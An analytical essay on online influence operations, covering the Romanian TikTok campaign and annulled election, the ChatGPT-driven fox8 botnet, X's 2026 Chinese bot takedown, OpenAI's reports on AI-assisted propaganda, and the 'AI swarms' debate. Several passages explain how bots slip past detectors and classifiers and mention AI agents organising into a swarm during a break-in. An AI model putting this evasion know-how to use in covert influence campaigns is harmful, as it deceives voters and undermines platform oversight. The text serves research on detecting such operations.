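Centrality measures based on retweets do not apply to TikTok comments, because commenting on a video does not pass it on to the commenter's followers. Researchers could map who comments on whose videos, but the map would show only where accounts sought attention, not which people TikTok recommended a video to afterwards.

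By commenting on popular videos, an account without followers can reach the author's audience. TikTok's recommendation system may also treat comments as a sign of interest in a video or topic. According to VIGINUM, organisers told Georgescu's supporters to comment on popular posts, especially those of other candidates, using particular hashtags and emoji. The agency concludes that these comments helped push videos about Georgescu into people's feeds, citing an analysis by the Center for AI & Digital Humanism. This is plausible, but no published test shows what the system would have recommended without the comments.

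Likes and watch time (how long people watch a video) are other signals that organisers can fake. As with like rates on X, a few bots can raise the average watch time of a new video much more than that of a popular one. For example, if 100 strangers watch an average of 12 seconds of a 30-second video and 20 bots then play it to the end, the average rises to 15 seconds. After the first push, the video has to hold the attention of real people.

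Coordination is also harder to detect. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) looks for accounts that post identical videos, the same sequences of hashtags or links to the same website at about the same time. In one group of 68 accounts, 21 had automatically generated names made up of "user" and a long number. These methods would probably miss accounts that only comment, and most of the accounts TikTok removed in Romania seem to have only commented.

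### Volunteers with instructions

Many of the accounts that promoted Georgescu belonged to real supporters. Through a Telegram channel called Propagator, created in June 2024, they received videos to post, hashtags to use, and advice to screen-record and edit the videos so that TikTok would treat the copies as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on the day of the first round, which Georgescu won, and 5,005 a week later.

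TikTok told the authorities about 1,183 accounts that had used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. Of these, 157 had joined TikTok after the channel began, and 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote that the rest belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily. "The rest" could be between 80% and 94% of the accounts, depending on which of the two groups it excludes and whether they overlap.

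TikTok also found 83 accounts that had posted 2,912 comments containing Georgescu's name and a particular string of emoji. Georgescu's official account wrote 23% of these comments, and the other accounts averaged about 27 each.

These supporters resemble the Indian volunteers who posted tweets from shared documents, although some may have hoped for money. Šlerka describes a Telegram conversation in which a group member promised payment to committed supporters but also insisted that nobody had ever received anything.

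### Who paid the influencers

About 130 influencers, with some 8 million followers in total, took part in a campaign through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. They urged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with praise for Georgescu. According to the interior ministry, the campaign's content ranked ninth in TikTok's worldwide trends. VIGINUM reports a price of about €78 for an influencer with 20,000 followers. At that rate per follower, the whole campaign would have cost about €31,000.

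The Romanian tax authority and the news site Snoop traced this campaign to the PNL, a liberal party with its own candidate. The party's PR agency, Kensington Communication, says somebody changed the agreed hashtag from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and verticality" without its knowledge, and filed a criminal complaint. The PNL may therefore have paid for publicity that helped a rival. FameUp denies promoting any candidate.

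The House Judiciary Committee report uses the PNL's role to argue that a Romanian party had funded the alleged Russian campaign. This claim goes too far, because the reporting connects the PNL with the influencers' videos, not with the fake accounts.

Other money came from Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman. TikTok confirmed that he had spent $381,000 in the month before the vote on gifts to users who promoted Georgescu. Viewers buy such gifts during live broadcasts, and creators can exchange them for money. Creators keep 30% to 50% of the price, according to Šlerka, so they would have received between $114,000 and $190,000. In 2025 prosecutors charged Peșchir with 265 counts of bribing voters through gifts worth about $879,000, given over a longer period. They also accused him of helping to finance the fake accounts.

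A supposedly South African company, FA Agency, offered influencers €1,000 to share a video promoting Georgescu. *Le Monde* found that FA Agency was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos. VIGINUM found technical links between FA Agency, the casino marketer and a Ukrainian advertising agency, but such links do not show who ordered the campaign.

### How much each source contributed

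No published study has measured how much of Georgescu's reach came from fake accounts, influencers, volunteers or TikTok's recommendations. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes fake engagement, undisclosed influencer marketing and livestream gifts as parts of the campaign, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Even with better data, their effects would be difficult to separate, because a bot's comment on an influencer's video could lead TikTok to recommend a volunteer's video, which real people then watch and share.

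DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) gives the best-known figure, 1.4 billion views by the end of November for the main hashtags associated with Georgescu. That would be about 170 views for each of TikTok's 8.1 million Romanian users, but some views may have come from abroad, and adding up hashtags can count the same video several times. The total can also include videos critical of Georgescu, since critics use a candidate's name as a hashtag too.

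Some of the growth also followed Georgescu's first-round victory. His followers grew about 27-fold during November, from about 20,000 to more than 540,000. According to VIGINUM, they tripled between 10 and 24 November. If both figures are right, they grew ninefold over the rest of the month, partly after the first round had made him famous. Between 6 December and 27 January, the hashtags gained another 1.7 billion views, more than they had received by the end of November. News about the annulment probably explains much of this.

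A survey by the polling firm Survation for the campaign group Global Witness provides the best evidence that TikTok's recommendations mattered. Among the Romanian TikTok users surveyed, all aged 18 to 35, 73% said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often, whether or not they followed him. But the survey relied on memory, and it cannot show whether TikTok recommended the videos because of fake engagement or because real viewers found them interesting.

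The operation used many accounts. The biggest network on TikTok was more than 1,200 times the size of the Italian squad of 22 bots. But the number of organisers may have been small, since a single vendor could sell comments from thousands of accounts. The only network that focused on Georgescu had 78 accounts, and there is no evidence that they made him popular. The case is therefore not evidence that a group of bots, small or large, can transform an election.

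### The case for and against the annulment

The Constitutional Court held that irregularities had "distorted the free and fair nature of the citizens' vote" and given candidates unequal opportunities, but it did not claim to know how many votes the campaign had changed. It also cited the lack of transparency in campaign funding. Newsday (2024) reported that the court found that one candidate, whom it did not name, had improperly received preferential treatment.

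This is a reasonable argument in principle. Rules on campaign money would be weak if a court could enforce them only after proving how hidden spending had changed votes. TikTok confirmed that one man had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no spending. The run-off was also two days away, and annulling an election is much harder once the winner has taken office.

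TikTok's own rules may also have favoured Georgescu. The company said it had classified every candidate's official account as political, which restricted some features. According to the Romanian Intelligence Service, TikTok treated posts from unofficial accounts promoting Georgescu as entertainment and showed them without those restrictions, while it heavily filtered other candidates' posts. These claims could both be true, and if so, TikTok's practices would have favoured a candidate whose support came mainly from unofficial accounts.

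The main objection is that the court cancelled millions of valid votes on evidence that the public could not check. The same court had confirmed the result four days earlier. The intelligence documents were short summaries, and Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article, argues that they contained no proof of Russian interference. Šlerka wrote that nobody had been able to prove such interference as of May 2025. According to The Record, Lasconi, who had hoped to win the run-off, condemned the decision, saying that nine million citizens had expressed their preference.

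Georgescu appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case in March 2025. It found that the right to free elections he relied on covers legislative elections, not presidential ones. The court did not rule on whether the annulment was justified.

Nobody has shown how the campaign affected the vote. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place, so he would have had to lose roughly a sixth of his voters to miss the run-off. The 265 people in the bribery case are far too few to account for that lead unless they persuaded many others. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a small effect could have changed who qualified to face him.

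The American surveys found no measurable change in attitudes after exposure to Russian accounts, but they are only loosely comparable because they concerned an election between two very famous candidates. A little-known candidate has much more to gain from visibility. Still, distrust of politicians was already widespread in Romania, and polls may have missed support that existed before the last fortnight. VIGINUM believes there was a sophisticated manipulation campaign, but it also states that overrepresentation online is not enough to explain a vote.

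### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to elections. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, the case concerns how TikTok handled the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommendations, and its policies on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to manage the risks properly, but not that Russia was responsible or that anyone's vote changed.

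The European Commission's investigation of TikTok is still open almost two years later. On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, but the Commission has not found that TikTok broke the law. Regnier added that other European elections could supply further evidence, as DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament had already called the slow response "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

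On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's recommendation system, the first time it had done so for any social media platform, according to Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026). The findings concern the "rabbit hole" effect, in which people see more and more videos of the same kind, and belong to a separate case that the Commission opened in February 2024, before the Romanian election.

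The election case could still produce better evidence, because the Commission can demand internal data that outside researchers do not have. TikTok could, for example, compare how often it recommended videos about Georgescu before and after the fake comments appeared. Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations.

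## Accounts written by language models: from the fox8 network to those X disclosed in 2026

South Korean agents pasted the same text into several accounts, and Indian volunteers copied tweets from shared lists, because writing hundreds of different messages takes time. A language model can write them in minutes, in almost any language and in the voice of any invented person. A few people could therefore run many more convincing accounts than before, though they would still need to get people to read the posts. Researchers who look for copied text would no longer find these accounts.

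### How fox8 gave itself away

The fox8 network was a group of Twitter bots that used ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly to promote cryptocurrencies. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) identified 1,140 of its accounts because the operator had mistakenly let them tweet ChatGPT's refusals. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT often gave a stock refusal that included the words "as an AI language model".

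The researchers searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news, and the researchers found 1,140 accounts that had linked to at least one of the three.

The three websites, all registered within two days in February 2023, looked like news outlets, but they took their articles from publishers such as *Forbes* and urged visitors to install suspicious software. As far as anyone knows, the operation was commercial, although a political group could use the same method.

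The network was probably larger than 1,140 accounts, because the search could find only bots that had posted a refusal. Those bots had posted just 1,205 refusals in total, barely more than one each, so other bots had probably posted none. The average bot had 74 followers, of which about 14 were among the 1,140. If all 74 were fellow bots and they followed one another at random, the network would have had about 6,000 accounts (1,140 × 74 / 13.7). This is the upper limit from these figures, and the true number is probably lower.

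### What the bots posted, and to whom

About 26% of the bots' posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Many people have a similar mix, but it varied less among the bots than it does among people. Many of the bots posted selfies stolen from other sites. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or hijacked them.

Four fifths of the refusals answered requests for harmful or abusive content. Harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal, so most of the operator's requests may still have been harmless. Another 12% of the refusals came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as reading a particular tweet. Many of these were in replies, which suggests that the operator used ChatGPT to hold conversations. Sometimes the bots chatted with each other.

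Yang and Menczer did not measure how many real people saw the posts. With 74 followers, some of them bots, a typical account could have reached only a few dozen people directly. One of the three websites had its own Twitter account, and many of the replies, retweets and likes on its posts came from fox8 bots. ChatGPT let the operator post more varied text, but there is no evidence that this attracted an audience.

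### Whether detectors caught them

Botometer rated almost all of the fox8 bots as human. Its builders had trained that version before ChatGPT came out, and the bots' profiles and behavior looked ordinary.

Tools for detecting AI-written text did little better. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the refusals, which ChatGPT had certainly written. OpenAI's own classifier gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets covered the whole range. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account, they could separate the bots fairly well from an equal number of people. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors; even "amen" scored over 60 out of 100. Bots that use language models were probably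 rare at the time, so false positives far outnumbered correct detections, as can happen with any bot detector.

The bots were easier to recognise as a group, because they followed one another and shared the same links. Ariyarathne and colleagues later included fox8 in their tests of how accounts' behaviour changes over time. The order in which a fox8 bot posted, replied and retweeted changed about as much as a person's did, but its mix of text, links, hashtags and images changed more. The bots also behaved very much like one another, which is hard to notice when looking at a single account.

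A more careful operator could have filtered out the refusals with a keyword search or used a model without safeguards. This evidence therefore covers only one careless operator using a model from 2023, and the number of careful operators is unknown.

### X's 200 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Two hundred of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI data centres and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". These accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X did not explain the accounts' ties to China, give figures for their reach or describe what the rest of the farm was doing.

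Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched the university's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag shown in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill found at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had suspended the accounts after two or three posts each, probably before they could gain followers. Linvill called the affair a "non-story" and said that no real people had seen the posts.

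That last claim goes a little beyond his data, because people can see a post without liking it or replying. Linvill's 59 accounts are also less than a third of the 200, and his search covered only one hashtag. X could settle the matter by publishing the posts' view counts. Still, accounts that lasted for two or three posts and received no likes are very unlikely to have influenced a national debate.

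X's announcement had 3.2 million views. The posts that Linvill found would have needed to average about 35,000 views to match that. The announcement included screenshots of the bots' messages, so X almost certainly showed them to more people than the bots did.

### OpenAI's account of the campaign

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had already described what was probably the same campaign. It mentions #capacityauction and similar cartoons. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and asked for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. It believes the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

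Much of the material was accurate, and the deception was mainly about who was posting it. The hashtag refers to an auction in which power plants sell future capacity to the grid operator PJM. Prices in that auction had reached their cap, and the bots linked to genuine local news about it.

The staff also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which describe plans to build lifelike Facebook personas, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, test which topics worked and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed the others. But OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". In a second Chinese campaign, which attacked American tariffs, most of the posts OpenAI identified had little or no visible engagement.

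OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign. Its finding that the campaign had little reach is more credible because it runs against that interest. OpenAI's claim that the campaign was still significant deserves more scepticism. It based that claim on the campaign having shown Chinese operators testing messages against American AI infrastructure.

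### Checking a takedown without a list of accounts

Twitter gave researchers data on the six networks it removed before the 2022 midterms, which let them count the likes on every tweet. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, according to DiResta, who worked there. Only the platform can see internet addresses, devices and login patterns. But outside researchers could follow an operation across several platforms, and their findings did not always support the platform's description.

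In August 2026, X published screenshots but no list of accounts. Outsiders could still date part of the campaign and show that it got very little attention by searching archives for text or hashtags in the screenshots and comparing X's claims with OpenAI's report. They were lucky that one hashtag, #capacityauction, was obscure. A search for #datacenters, which the campaign also used, would have returned posts by many real people.

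Without a list of the 200,000 accounts, nobody outside X can check whether they formed a single network, whether some belonged to real people, or whether China's government was involved with them.

### Real opponents who look like bots

Many Americans oppose data centres for reasons that have nothing to do with China, and news of a bot network can make them look like part of the network. Bloomberg's headline *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) suggests that the accounts had an effect, but OpenAI had not found that they did. Bolt's *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* (2026) goes further and describes the whole farm as campaigning against data centres, though only 200 of its accounts posted about them.

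Suppose, for example, that 10,000 real people criticise data centres on X and 200 bots join in. Dismissing a random critic as a Chinese bot would be wrong 98% of the time. If the bots post only two or three times each and the people post more often, the same guess about a random post would be wrong even more often.

TechRadar reported that Republicans had called on the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a suspected Chinese operation, although by its figures Republicans led 55% of that opposition. It also noted that real data support many of the concerns about electricity demand and bills.

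Warnings about bots can also have side effects. Yang and Menczer cite research suggesting that telling people about bots in advance may strengthen their existing biases. People might, for example, become quicker to see bots among those who disagree with them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) write that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. If an operator's accounts had no audience, the announcement that they had been removed could help the operator more than their posts did.

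Nobody seems to have measured whether X's announcement changed how people saw the opponents of data centres. Even if it did, that would not justify keeping such operations secret, since people have a right to know that foreign accounts are posing as their neighbours. But X could have reduced the risk to real critics by saying how few people had seen the posts.

### Fake institutes and fake journalists

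Two campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026, "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark", got more attention than the data-centre bots, mostly through people who did not know they were helping. OpenAI describes both in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

Bogus Bylines was an Iranian campaign, possibly run by a firm for hire. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes one under the byline "Ervin B. Hoskins", which warned readers of a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which received few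 likes, views or replies.

The number of articles overstates the campaign's success. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. Hoskins also posted on Daily Kos, in a section where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor is a better example of access to an established outlet. It published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

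In Dark Clark, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently believed it was genuine. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish site covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

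Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far. The scale grades operations from one to six by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. The operators had reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. OpenAI caught them taking credit for events they had not caused, but the school event and the politician's response were real.

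Two less successful campaigns show a similar difference between social media accounts and other channels. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that ranked countries by their "sovereignty". OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website, and 34 were copies of other people's work. The other campaign, Newstop Africa, on which OpenAI published figures in 2025, used an AI newsreader in its videos.

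| Campaign | Response to its ordinary social media posts | What got more attention |
|---|---|---|
| Newstop Africa | 172 followers on X, at most four retweets per post | YouTube videos, with about 5,100 views each |
| International Burke Institute | Few views | Telegram channels, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Bogus Bylines | Few likes, views or replies | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
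| Dark Clark | Not given | A hoax that led schools to hold events |

Both the more and the less successful efforts used AI-written text. ChatGPT wrote posts for one of the Telegram channels and polished the Iranian articles, so the quality of the writing probably doesn't explain the difference in success. The more successful efforts used an audience that already existed or that the operators had built over time.

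Linvill told NPR that AI did help the Iranians write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have found much harder a few years earlier. Published articles reach an outlet's readers, so better writing can indirectly increase a group's reach.

### The argument about AI swarms

People still directed all of these campaigns, even when ChatGPT did some of the writing. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could take over most of the work. An agent is an AI system that can plan and act on its own, for example by running a social media account. The researchers define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that:

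- keep their identities and memories over time;
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt as people and platforms respond;
- need very little human supervision;
- can work on several platforms.

One person could then run thousands of personas.

Such a swarm could coordinate without behaving identically. For example, one agent might pose as a nurse complaining about her electricity bill on Monday, another as a retired engineer worrying about the grid on Wednesday, and a third as a student joking about data centres at the weekend. The posts would share no text, link or hashtag, and no two would appear in the same minute, so the methods that caught the South Korean agents would not detect them.

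Amplification is harder to disguise, because the bots have to promote the same content. If 22 bots each retweet all 100 of a politician's posts, every pair has 100 retweets in common, which is easy to notice. If each bot instead retweets ten of the posts at random, a pair will share only one on average, the same as two independent fans who each retweet ten. But each post then gets about two retweets from the group instead of 22, and the operator would need 220 bots to get back to 22. Language models make it easier to give 220 accounts convincing personalities, but the operator still has to register them, keep them from being suspended and find them followers.

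### Experiments with AI agents and AI-written propaganda

Much of Schroeder and colleagues' argument about swarms is prediction, which they distinguish from what has already happened. They cite several experiments that support parts of the argument.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of language-model agents play a game in which pairs tried to choose the same name for something. The agents developed shared conventions without central instruction, and a committed minority could make the rest adopt a different one. This is good evidence that agents can coordinate among themselves, but they were influencing other agents, not people.

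In an experiment with people, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a committed minority could overturn a convention in a small online group once it made up about a quarter of the members. At that rate, 22 bots might be enough in a group of 88, counting the bots. But the convention was an arbitrary name in a game, and a political belief is much harder to change.

Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the older ones. The experiment could not test whether the site would attract more readers, because participants were given the articles to read.

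The same is true of laboratory studies in which conversations with a language model changed deeply held beliefs. The participants had agreed to talk to the model, whereas a bot on social media first has to get users' attention.

The technical part of the argument, that large numbers of agents can work together, is no longer speculative. In 2026, according to TechRadar, OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, organised themselves into a "swarm". They were attacking computer systems, not trying to persuade voters, and none of the influence campaigns OpenAI described that year seems to have used such a swarm.

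### Whether reach is the real limit

Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations at OpenAI, gave the main reply to such warnings in 2024, a year before the swarm paper. He said AI could help operators produce more content and translate it better, but would not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024).

Schroeder and colleagues see the narrow reach of Russia's 2016 operation, and the lack of any measured effect on opinions, as signs of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the Russian staff already produced far more posts than most Americans ever saw. If the problem was that most people did not follow or retweet the accounts, ten times as many posts would not have solved it.

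Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve by running millions of small tests to see which messages work best. If 1% of the people who see one version of a post like it, compared with 2% for another version, a simple test needs about 2,300 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A million such tests would require about 4.6 billion views. The accounts that Linvill found had no engagement, so an agent running them would have had no responses to learn from.

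The quality of a bot's writing can still affect its reach. Swarms could use patient, friendly conversation to win followers in a community before they mention politics. The Danish students' bots gained thousands of followers even without a modern language model, though mostly by following people first. Good writing may also matter more than it did on Twitter in 2016, because recommendation systems can show one very appealing post to many strangers even if its author has no followers. The data-centre bots had this opportunity on X in January 2026, but X suspended them almost immediately.

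If reach is the main limit, the best defences make accounts and audiences harder to fake. Schroeder and colleagues propose, among other things, that platforms stop counting artificial engagement when they rank posts, and that governments disrupt the market for fake accounts and likes. They also suggest ways for people to prove they are human without revealing their names, but acknowledge that many people lack identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

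The failed campaigns on record are not a representative sample, because OpenAI can report only on people who used its own models and whom it caught. In February it had described a Chinese strategy that favoured open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers, and it later noted the irony that the Chinese operators had used American AI to criticise American AI. OpenAI would have no record of a swarm built with open-weight models run in this way.
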